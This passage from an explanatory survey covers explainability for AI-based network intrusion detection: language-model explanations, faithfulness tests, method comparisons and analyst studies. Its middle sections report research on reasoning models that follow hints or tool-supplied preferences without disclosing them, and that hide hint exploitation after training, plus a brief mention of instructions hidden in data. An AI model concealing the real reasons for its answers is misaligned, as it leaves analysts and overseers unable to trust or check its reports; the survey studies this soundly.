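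A buyer who sees only alerts can still try to build a rougher tree if it keeps its own flow records. It can label the flows that raised an alert and train a tree to predict the labels. Trustee's procedure needs only the model's answers on a fixed set of inputs, so recorded alerts could in principle replace those answers. The tree might show, for example, that nearly all alerts involve one subnet or one port. However, the product may use features that the buyer's records lack, and without query access the buyer cannot change an input to check whether the product actually uses a rule in the tree.

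## Explanations written by language models

Some newer products include a language model, so a buyer who sees only alerts may still get a plain-English paragraph with each one. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues covers 87 core studies, 20 of which concern language models. These models can assist at every stage of alert screening.

An explanation written by a language model may reword the feature attributions of a separate detector, justify a verdict that the language model reached itself, or reproduce the reasoning text that the model wrote before its verdict. All three look the same on the analyst's screen, but they reveal different things about the decision.

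### One alert, three kinds of text

Suppose the small detector from the SHAP example scores the accounts laptop at 0.80. SHAP attributes 0.40 to connection rate, 0.30 to distinct destinations and 0 to time of day. The product passes these numbers to a language model, which writes: "This laptop made 212 connections to 180 machines late at night, which is typical of a worm." The laptop made its connections at noon, and time of day had no effect on the score. The language model also added the worm, which is not in the attributions. It could also have reversed the order of the two features, or written that the connection rate lowered the score. If the attributions were wrong, an accurate rewording would repeat the error.

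A language model can also judge the flow record itself, without a detector. Suppose it labels the laptop's record "malicious" and, when the analyst asks why, writes that 94 percent of the connections got no answer, which suggests scanning. The figure is correct, but the verdict may have come from something else in the prompt, such as a note from the previous shift calling the laptop "probably infected". Such an error is harder to catch than an invented time of day because there are no attributions to compare the text with. The model also wrote the justification after the verdict, so the justification cannot have caused the verdict.

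A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, might list the unanswered connections, consider whether an inventory tool made them, find no record of one and conclude that the laptop is infected. The model uses this text as input when it produces the verdict, so the text can affect it. The text can still leave out the note from the previous shift. If the product then summarizes the reasoning for the analyst, the summary may leave out more.

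Language models can make factual mistakes when they interpret raw network data. In *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (2024), a model that classified flows and explained its answers mistook protocol number 139, the Host Identity Protocol, for NetBIOS, an older Windows networking service that uses port 139. The model also treated a port value of 0 as a sign of malicious traffic and got geographical locations wrong. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a junior analyst would have trouble spotting those that remain.

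### Checking a rewording against the numbers

Rewording can turn feature attributions into plain descriptions of what a device did. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) gives the example of telling an administrator that a camera sent an unusual number of connection requests to many destinations, instead of reporting a high feature weight. Reworded text is the easiest of the three kinds to check, because the attributions are recorded and can be compared with it.

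*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that does this check automatically. One component writes the text. Another extracts each feature the text mentions, with its value, rank and direction of effect, and compares them with the SHAP table. A third turns any mismatch into instructions for a rewrite. For the laptop, the check would find that the text gave time of day an effect it did not have. It might miss the worm, because the worm is not a feature.

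The check can also make mistakes, because a language model does the extraction. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites evidence that language models match human judges on broad qualities of a text but are weaker at verifying numbers. It is therefore safer to have ordinary software do the comparison.

*NEURON* (2026) generates explanations for doctors. Over 30 repeated runs, the factors mentioned in its texts accounted for 94.2 percent of the total SHAP attribution. The texts scored 0.793 on a measure of how well a reader could make sense of them, compared with 0.270 for the SHAP output alone. User studies are still needed to show whether better-sounding text leads to better decisions.

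Coverage is a weak test of accuracy. A text about the laptop that mentioned only the connection rate would cover 0.40 of the 0.70, or 57 percent. A text that mentioned both features would cover 100 percent, even if it wrongly said that they lowered the score. A buyer should also ask how often the generated text gets a feature's direction wrong and how often it adds a cause.

Causes added by a language model are easiest to identify when the detector never had access to the information. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses this to study how generated explanations treat different social groups. The researchers left attributes such as sex or ethnicity out of the predictive model's training, so they have no SHAP value and any mention of them must come from the language model. The same test would work on a network. If a detector does not use a device's country but the explanation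 gives the country as a cause, the language model added it. The paper also points out that two equally accurate texts can differ in tone, which matters when an analyst must quickly decide how seriously to take an alert.

When the list of features is short, a product could avoid most of these risks by using a fixed template, such as "Connection rate (212 a minute) raised the score by 0.40". The result is duller than generated prose, but the template cannot add a claim that the list doesn't support, such as that a worm caused the connections.

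### Explaining the traffic instead of the detector

Some systems give the language model no attributions. *eX-NIDS* (2025) sends it the record of a flow that a separate intrusion detection system has flagged and prompts it for an explanation. The system adds definitions of the features, the name for each protocol number and information about the network addresses to prevent mistakes like the one about protocol 139.

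The resulting text can describe the traffic correctly, but it cannot explain why the detector flagged the flow, because the language model has no information about that. If the prompt presents every flagged flow as malicious, the model will also tend to describe signs of an attack when the alert is false. In the base-rate example, where about 1,000 of 1,099 alerts were false, it could produce about 1,000 convincing accounts of attacks that never happened.

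Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, in *PAIEL* (2026), apply a similar idea to industrial protocols, which even experienced analysts find hard to read. Their main example is BACnet, the protocol that lets the heating, lighting and other systems in a building communicate. PAIEL takes a single packet and works as follows:

1. Extract the header, the content and the code that identifies the requested operation.
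2. Look up the code in a database that the team built by hand from the protocol's specification.
3. Search the specification documents for the passages most similar to the packet, and keep the best match.
4. Optionally, search more widely and have a language model condense the results.
5. Put the packet and the collected information into a prompt, and have a language model write the explanation.

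In one test packet, a request to write to a file contained the line "Record Data: 12". Without the added information, the language model described 12 as the length of the data in bytes, but with it, the model correctly described 12 as the value to be written.

Kaneko and colleagues evaluated the explanations in three ways. One of the authors, a network expert, rated their relevance and accuracy on 19 recordings that contained security alerts from a real building. On public recordings of BACnet and of DNP3, a protocol common in power systems, GPT-4o calculated the share of statements in each explanation that were supported by the supplied information. Seven analysts from security operations centres compared the full system with the language model alone, using their own packet files.

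| | Plain model | Retrieved passages only | Database only | Both | Both, condensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.18 | 3.26 | 3.23 | 3.63 | 3.82 |
| Accuracy (out of 5) | 4.86 | 4.60 | 4.89 | 4.89 | 4.84 |
| Supported statements, BACnet | not measured | 84.4% | 81.2% | 86.3% | 87.6% |
| Supported statements, DNP3 | not measured | 67.5% | 63.1% | 69.0% | 69.5% |

The added information made the explanations more relevant but hardly changed their accuracy. The plain model already scored 4.86 for accuracy, and the full system scored slightly less. On DNP3, about 30 percent of the full system's statements were not supported by the information it received.

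The analysts' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were more favourable. Willingness to use the summaries rose from 2.57 with the plain model to 4.29 with PAIEL, and the rating for time saved rose from 3.86 to 4.43. These are the opinions of seven people in one country, and the study reports no measured times. Readability fell from 3.71 to 3.29, apparently because the detail overwhelmed some analysts, and the rating for telling normal traffic from abnormal fell from 3.43 to 3.29. PAIEL therefore seems useful for understanding what a packet does, but not for deciding whether an alert is real.

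Kaneko and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean the share of an explanation's statements that are supported by the supplied information. An explanation could therefore score 100 percent and still be wrong about why the detector raised the alert.

### Why a fluent justification may not be the reason

A language model learns to write by predicting how text continues, and developers then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Neither kind of training requires the model's explanation of a decision to match the calculation that produced it. When an analyst asks why the laptop is malicious, the model is likely to give the kind of reason that security writers usually give. It can produce the same explanation whether its verdict depended on the unanswered connections or on the note from the previous shift.

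The real cause of a model's answer can be something few people would think to ask about. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program. In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers that one function returns. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", which did not match how the code used them. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The misleading names were the main cause, so a justification that discussed only the arithmetic would have missed it.

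Reasoning text is more likely to give the real reason for an answer than an explanation written afterwards, because it can influence the answer. But a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing steps that don't affect it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence of this, along with findings that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. If that holds in security work, the written steps of a long investigation deserve more trust than those for an alert that the model could have classified without them.

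Contradictions can also expose unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions, without any planted hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, with a different argument each time. An assistant would show this sign if it answered yes to both "Is laptop A more suspicious than laptop B?" and "Is laptop B more suspicious than laptop A?", even if each argument sounded sensible.

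### Whether reasoning models mention the hints they use

Researchers can test reasoning text more directly by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the reasoning text should mention the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average, so length was not a sign of honesty. When the researchers rewarded a model in training for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them in less than 2 percent of cases.

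Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters. The models answered 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best, and model size explained little of the difference.

How often the hint appeared in the model's reasoning also depended on the kind of hint. A claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation appeared only 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for the opinion of a supposed Stanford professor and 79.4 percent for an answer key that someone had obtained without permission. This is discouraging for security work, where the most likely hints are an earlier verdict on the same device and a senior colleague's opinion.

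Published faithfulness rates for a single model also vary widely. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues found 39 percent and Young found 74.8 percent. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59 percent, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young attributes the gap with Chen's result to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of a mention. Judging the same responses by a different method raised Young's average from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. A faithfulness rate in a vendor's brochure would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing the hints and judging method used.

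In another of Young's comparisons, a rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A product that shows analysts only the final answer can therefore hide the only mention of the hint.

### Hints that arrive through tools

In these tests, the hint was part of the question, but a security assistant gets much of its information in other ways, such as by searching logs, opening tickets and looking up addresses. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it matters how the model receives the hint.

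The researchers gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, along with information about which answer the user would prefer, such as a liberal or a conservative one. This information appeared either in the user's message or, in exactly the same words, in a tool's output. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers then checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. This is stricter than checking for a mention, because a model can mention a preference without recording that it acted on it.

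They calculate the share of answers that follow a preference without any record of the decision as

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If CFR is 50 percent and VCR is 40 percent, then 30 percent of all answers follow the preference without recording the decision in their reasoning.

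All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. They also recorded it less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with drops of 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

The preferences concerned topics such as politics and ethics, so the experiment does not show how often an assistant's explanation hides its reasons for flagging a laptop. Another language model did the scoring, and a second model's scores agreed substantially but not perfectly. Still, the pattern held for every model, and it affects the text that security assistants rely on. That text also includes material from outside the organisation, some of which an attacker may have written. Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how well such assistants resist instructions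 hidden in their data.

Newer models will not necessarily be easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out how a model produced its output by studying its internal representations, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, and the computations that use them. It does not rely on what the model writes about itself.

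In 2026, Anthropic reported that its researchers had found a set of internal patterns in its model Claude. They named the set the J-space, after the Jacobian lens, the technique that revealed it. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. The main paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares these patterns to the small part of human mental activity that people can notice and put into words. For example, when the pattern for France is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

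A pattern that appears alongside an answer may play no part in producing it. To test whether the J-space mattered, the researchers prevented Claude from using it. Claude still interacted normally, but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". This result supports the claim that patterns in the J-space help cause Claude's behaviour.

The result leaves most of the model's behaviour unexplained. According to Anthropic, the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, including writing fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. If blocking the whole J-space changed the verdict on the laptop, an engineer would know that the verdict depended on something in the J-space, but not what. To find out, the engineer would have to change one pattern at a time, such as one that stands for "worm", and see whether the verdict changed.

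Karvonen and colleagues tested how well interpretability tools explain the everyday behaviour of language models. They edited prompts to see which changes affected a model's responses. Then they gave a second language model the original conversation and one proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, the second model could use one of three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions.

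The result held for two models under study and three families of predicting models. Similar tools had helped in earlier experiments, but those used models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour. In this test, the tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. The Jacobian lens was not among the tools, and the predictors could only read the internal activity, not change it. The finding therefore does not contradict Anthropic's, but it suggests that analysts should not expect these methods to provide a readable explanation of each alert soon.

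### What a buyer can use

Mechanistic interpretability requires researchers to record the values inside a neural network while it runs. To test whether those values cause an output, researchers must also change them before the calculation continues. The buyer of a closed product usually cannot do either, because the buyer only sends data to the vendor's system and gets text back. Even the vendor may lack this access if it rents its language model from another company.

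When a model's parameters are public, outsiders can study its internal activity. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of Anthropic's result on an open model. PAIEL also used an open model, so a company that ran the system itself could in principle study the model in this way. The company would need specialists, and few security operations centres employ any.

Query access allows an easier test. A user who suspects that the note from the previous shift determined the verdict on the laptop can delete the note, resubmit the record and compare the answers. One comparison is not enough, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each of their original prompts. A buyer who sees only alerts cannot run this test and has to rely on the vendor to run it.

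## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

Usually nobody knows what a model used to reach a decision, so researchers can't directly check whether an explanation is faithful. Instead, they work out what should happen if it is faithful and test whether that happens. Four such tests are common.

| Test | Expected result if the explanation is faithful | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the features named as important | The score falls sharply | Query access |
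| Repeat the explanation, or change the input slightly | The explanation stays the same, as long as the model reacts in the same way | Query access and the explanation method |
| Randomise the model's parameters | The explanation changes | Internal access |
| Plant a known shortcut in the training data | The explanation names the shortcut | The ability to train the model |

A buyer who can query the model can remove features and, if the explanation method needs no internal access, repeat explanations. Normally only the vendor can randomise the parameters or retrain the model. A buyer who sees only alerts cannot run any of these tests.

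### Removing the features named as important

If an explanation names the features that a model relied on, removing those features should lower the model's score. HiFi-XAI and xNIDS both claim an advantage over SHAP and LIME based on this test.

For instance, the small detector from the SHAP example gives the accounts laptop a score of 0.80, against a baseline of 0.10. Removing the connection rate (A) lowers the score to 0.20, and removing the number of distinct destinations (B) lowers it to 0.30. Removing the time of day (C) does not change the score.

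The drops are 0.60, 0.50 and 0. They add up to 1.10, although the score was only 0.70 above the baseline, because removing either A or B also removes the 0.40 that they produce together. The test counts that 0.40 twice, whereas SHAP splits it between A and B. A mismatch between removal drops and Shapley values is therefore not evidence of an error in either.

Researchers usually test only the order in which an explanation ranks the features. They remove the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and record how fast the model's score falls.

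| Order given by the explanation | Score after removing one feature | Score after removing two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B, A, C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C, A, B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A lower average is better, so the test correctly rejects an explanation that puts the time of day first. But the sizes of the numbers don't affect the result, so an explanation that gave A 0.69 and B 0.01 would score the same as SHAP's, which gave them 0.40 and 0.30.

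Removing one feature at a time can also miss features that the model uses. Suppose a detector raises an alert if either the connection rate or the packet rate is high, and both are high for the laptop. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both seem irrelevant until the tester removes them together. The VPN classifier had this kind of redundancy across many interchangeable shortcuts.

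### Unnatural inputs

The removal test is open to the same objection as SHAP, because it also creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Suppose a tester sets the laptop's connection rate to zero but keeps its 180 destinations. If the score falls, the tester cannot determine whether the model lost important information or reacted unpredictably to impossible traffic.

One response is to use more realistic replacement values. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced parts of pictures with blurred copies of themselves, which keeps the result closer to a real photograph. For traffic, the equivalent would be a connection rate that fits the laptop's other features. But any rate that fits 180 destinations is at least 180 connections a minute, so the score would barely fall and the rate would look unimportant. It is better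 to remove such closely related features together.

Another reply is to retrain the model. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a test by Hooker and colleagues in which researchers delete the most important pixels from the training images and train a new classifier on what remains. The new classifier has seen such images in training, so they are no longer unfamiliar. If its accuracy is much lower, the deleted pixels carried information that the rest of the image could not replace.

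Retraining removes the objection, but it tests a new model that may not work like the old one. When Tolay removed the feature that XGBoost had relied on most and retrained it, the F1 score hardly changed. An explanation that correctly named that feature would have failed Hooker's test. Many features in network data measure nearly the same thing, so the retraining test measures the dataset more than the detector.

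### Repeating the explanation

An analyst who explains the same alert twice should get the same answer. If the model and the input have not changed, any difference comes from the explanation method. Testers usually measure this as the share of the top features that two runs have in common:

overlap = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k

where T₁ and T₂ are the sets of the k highest-ranked features from each run. Low overlap is a reason to distrust a method, but high overlap is weak evidence in its favour. A method that always listed the same ten features, whatever the alert, would have a perfect overlap of 1.

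Changing the input slightly is a harder test to interpret, because the model may react to the change. Tolay avoided this problem by counting only changes that left the decision the same and the confidence nearly the same. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (*Sensors*, 2026) instead used DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for a very small input change that alters the classifier's decision, and compared the top ten features before and after the change. The table gives the average overlap for 100 samples from each of three public datasets. The last column gives the average overlap between two random lists of ten features, which is 10 divided by the number of features.

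| Dataset | Features | SHAP | LIME | Two random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

LIME's lists changed less than SHAP's on every dataset, which makes LIME more robust by the study's standard but not necessarily more faithful. DeepFool changed the neural networks' decisions in 80 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and network. When a decision changes, the reasons for it have probably changed too, and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

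SHAP's overlap on BoT-IoT is lower than chance, possibly because SHAP was explaining a different class after the change. If the ranking used signed values, features that had supported the old class would count against the new one and rank lower. The LIME results also need checking, since Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT have the same mean and confidence interval to three decimals.

The study also measured whether the top features included any that DeepFool had changed. SHAP did better than LIME on this measure. The preprint of *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* called the result "causal alignment", but the peer-reviewed version calls it feature alignment and makes no causal claim. The weaker wording is right, because a single match counted as a success, which is easy to achieve if DeepFool changes many features at once.

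### Randomising the model

Some explanations look sensible because they describe the input, even if they don't reflect what the model does with it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed a test for this problem in saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned parameters with random ones, working back layer by layer from the output, and made a new map at each stage. A map that stays the same throughout cannot depend on what the classifier learned.

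Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for a properly trained one, the map does not explain how the images relate to their labels. In their example, an explanation that stayed the same after diagnoses were randomly assigned to CT scans would not show how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

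Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients from one of the network's later layers, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the parameters were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that many methods gave sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network trained on shuffled labels.

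The result for integrated gradients was mixed, and a simple detector shows why. If the detector multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each feature a score equal to its value times its weight.

| Feature | Laptop's value | Trained weight | Attribution | Random weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections per minute | 212 | 0.002 | 0.42 | −0.002 | −0.42 |
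| Distinct destinations | 180 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Packets per flow | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Without the signs, the explanations for the two detectors look almost the same, because the large counts dominate whatever the weights are. The signs make the difference obvious, because the connections raise one score and lower the other. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in images. After randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of the object, and the ranking of pixels by attribution size stayed similar. When the ranking included signs, the similarity disappeared almost at once. A product that shows analysts only the size of each attribution would hide this difference.

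### Criticism of the randomisation test

Some researchers went on to use the test to rank explanation methods, with the greatest change counting as the best result. Binder and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. One common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor, which suggests that the maps are very different. A method that produced random numbers would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which may explain part of their success.

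Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful explanation may have to stay partly the same when a network's later layers are randomised, because those layers work only from the early layers' output. If the early layers of a detector ignore the time of day, no change to the later layers can make the detector use it, so a faithful explanation must assign the time of day zero importance both before and after randomisation. In some networks, connections that skip layers preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its outputs often remained similar to the original outputs, so its explanations should have remained similar too.

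The randomisation test and the removal test can also give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation did badly when Binder and colleagues randomised the network, but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when they removed parts of the image. One possible reason is that the edges of objects matter to most image classifiers, so a method that marks edges will often find influential pixels even if its output depends little on the particular classifier. Similarly, a tool that named the connection rate in every alert could do well in a removal test on scanning attacks.

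Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a good explanation should depend on the model's parameters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition, so passing it proves little. Failing it is serious only if the model's outputs also changed, so a tester should check them first. With that precaution, the test can still catch methods that ignore the model, and researchers continue to use it, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

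### Planting a shortcut

A tester who controls the training can create a case where part of the correct explanation is known in advance. For example, the tester could add a meaningless feature that is 1 for nearly all attacks and 0 for nearly all harmless traffic, then train the detector. A faithful explanation of the detector's alerts should rank this feature among the most important.

The tester must first confirm that the detector learned the shortcut, by switching the feature from 1 to 0 and checking that the score falls. Otherwise, the result can be misleading. The *Sensors* study added an unrelated feature before training, and after DeepFool had changed the inputs, LIME often ranked that feature at or near the top. SHAP did so less often. The study counts this against LIME, but LIME was wrong only if the classifier ignored the feature. Training with the feature gave the classifiers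 a chance to learn a false pattern, and if one did, LIME was right to report it and SHAP missed it. The rankings alone cannot show whether a classifier used the feature.

Even a well-run test covers only the kind of shortcut the tester planted. A single feature that nearly determines the label is easy to find, while a real shortcut may be spread over dozens of bytes, as in the VPN classifier. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, success with planted behaviour also did not carry over to ordinary language models.

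### Six methods compared on security tasks

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) made the most thorough comparison for security in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They rebuilt four published neural-network systems. Two detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files, and one finds vulnerabilities in source code. They then explained the systems' decisions with six methods: LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and keeps the total constant from layer to layer.

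Warnecke and colleagues judged the methods by six criteria:

- **Descriptive accuracy:** how fast the score falls when they remove the top features.
- **Sparsity:** whether the method gives most features a value near zero, so that an analyst has only a few to check.
- **Completeness:** whether the method produces a usable explanation for every input.
- **Stability:** whether repeated runs give the same top features.
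- **Efficiency:** whether the explanation is quick enough not to delay an expert's work.
- **Robustness:** whether an attacker can separate the explanation from the decision.

The table gives averages over the four systems for the criteria that they measured as numbers.

| | Score left after removal (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
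| LIME | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.2 s |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 180 s |
| SHAP | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 4.8 s |
| Gradients | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.005 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.3 s |
| LRP | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.05 s |

Integrated gradients and LRP did best overall, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend them to anyone with access to the model's internals. Both methods use those internals directly, while LIME, SHAP and LEMNA estimate the model's behaviour from altered copies of the input. *SoK* (2022), a later comparison on three security applications, also found integrated gradients effective but reported practical problems with using the explanations.

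The gap in stability comes partly from the set-up. Gradient methods use no random numbers, so they score 1.00 automatically. Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME and LEMNA 500 altered copies for each input, a tenth of the number Ribeiro and colleagues used in their timing example. For one of the Android systems, whose inputs can have more than 500,000 features, the overlap between SHAP runs was below 0.01. More copies would probably have improved stability, but the runs would have taken longer.

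Completeness was a more basic problem. For one harmless Android app, SHAP returned a list of zeros. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can explain a decision only if some of the altered copies get a different decision. Deleting features often makes a malicious app look harmless but hardly ever makes a harmless app look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues required at least 5 percent of the copies to get the opposite label, and with one of the Android systems, only 31 percent of harmless apps met that threshold. A security operations centre could accept this if it explained only alerts. It would be a serious gap for a team that also wanted to explain attacks the product had missed, because the product labels these as harmless.

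On robustness, Warnecke and colleagues relied on earlier research showing that people can manipulate an explanation so that it no longer reflects the model's decision.

These results do not transfer directly to network traffic, since none of the four systems monitors it. Many of their features are also easier to remove, because an Android app is still plausible without a certain permission, but a flow must contain packets. Wei and colleagues found that integrated gradients did worse than xNIDS in their own removal test on intrusion detectors. A good removal score also does not resolve the objection by Bilodeau and colleagues that attributions are a poor guide to the effect of changing one feature.

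For people without internal access, Warnecke and colleagues recommend LIME or a surrogate. To build a surrogate, the user trains a new neural network to imitate the product's answers, then applies a gradient method or LRP to this copy. When they tested surrogates with LRP on two of their systems, the top ten features for the copies overlapped with those for the originals by about 0.7 and 0.55. This was higher than the overlap with LIME or SHAP, but three to five of the ten features still differed.

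Applying the methods also exposed faults in all four systems. Warnecke and colleagues found influential features that had nothing to do with security, such as the number of letter-sized boxes in a PDF file.

### When explanations disagree

Different explanation methods often attribute the same decision to different features. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in 2022. It leaves an analyst with two explanations of one alert and no obvious way to choose between them.

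Warnecke and colleagues found that the top features differed considerably among their six methods. On the system that finds vulnerabilities, every method produced a different top ten. In one example, a program copies 100 characters into space for 50. Integrated gradients highlighted the command that fills the source text with characters. LIME highlighted the command that copies the text, and counted the filling command as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's answer because the copying causes the error, but that makes the answer more plausible, not more faithful. The removal test does not help much in choosing between the two methods, because the average score left after removal across this system's test cases was 0.57 for both.

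Sometimes both explanations are right because they measure different things. For the device with 200 connections a minute, for example, the plain gradient is 0 and the integrated gradients attribution is 1. If a product shows both without explaining the difference, they appear to contradict each other.

If two methods answer the same question but disagree, at least one is wrong. Suppose each tries to list the ten features that matter most to the model, and the lists share only three. Each of the true top ten can appear at most once in the combined 20 entries, or twice if it is one of the shared three. At most 13 entries can therefore be correct, which leaves at least seven errors, so one list must contain at least four. Agreement doesn't show that either method is right, because two identical lists can both be completely wrong.

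### Agreement in a cloud-security study

High agreement between two explanation methods does not prove that either is faithful, though it can look like proof. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) describes a system that watches how people use Amazon's cloud services and restricts sessions that look risky. The paper reports that LIME and SHAP agreed on the three most influential features in 91.4 percent of 500 high-risk cases. Two random choices of three features from the system's eight would match less than 2 percent of the time, because there are 56 possible choices.

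However, Pandey and colleagues applied the two methods to different models. They used SHAP on XGBoost, which learns from labelled examples, and LIME on an isolation forest, an anomaly detector made of many random trees that learns without labels. If the two models base their decisions on different features, faithful explanations should differ too, and agreement would be a sign that something is wrong.

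The way the data were made suggests a simpler reason for the agreement. All 8,500 records are synthetic, and Pandey and colleagues labelled them by ranges of a risk score, which is mainly a weighted sum of the eight features. Network address reputation, login time and request rate have the largest weights, together making up 57 percent of the total. SHAP also ranks these three features highest for XGBoost, as one would expect for a model trained to reproduce those labels. The isolation forest was trained without labels, but on the same artificial records, in which simulated attackers tend to have suspicious addresses and odd login times. A tool that ignored both models and always named these three features might therefore also have achieved high agreement.

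Pandey and colleagues conclude that their explanations are consistent across different kinds of model. The 91.4 percent figure supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. The researchers could have tested faithfulness more directly by running both methods on the isolation forest, removing the three features that the methods agreed on, and checking whether the anomaly score fell further than it did after removing three others. This test was possible because the general version of SHAP works on any model that returns a score.

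## Whether explanations help analysts make better decisions

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the analyst who reads it. Only tests with people can show whether it helps, and few have involved working analysts. The results so far are mixed. Practitioners say they like explanations, but the analysts in one monitored deployment hardly opened them. In a large experiment, analysts who saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons judged more emails correctly, but they also missed more of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared.

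### Liking, trusting, understanding and deciding

Studies often confuse four outcomes: an analyst likes an explanation, trusts the model more after reading it, understands the model better, or makes a correct decision about the alert. None of these guarantees the others. Suppose a product reports that the accounts laptop "behaves like a worm". The analyst likes this clear explanation, trusts the product more and disconnects the laptop, which was only running the inventory tool. The analyst has made the wrong decision and learned nothing about how the detector works.

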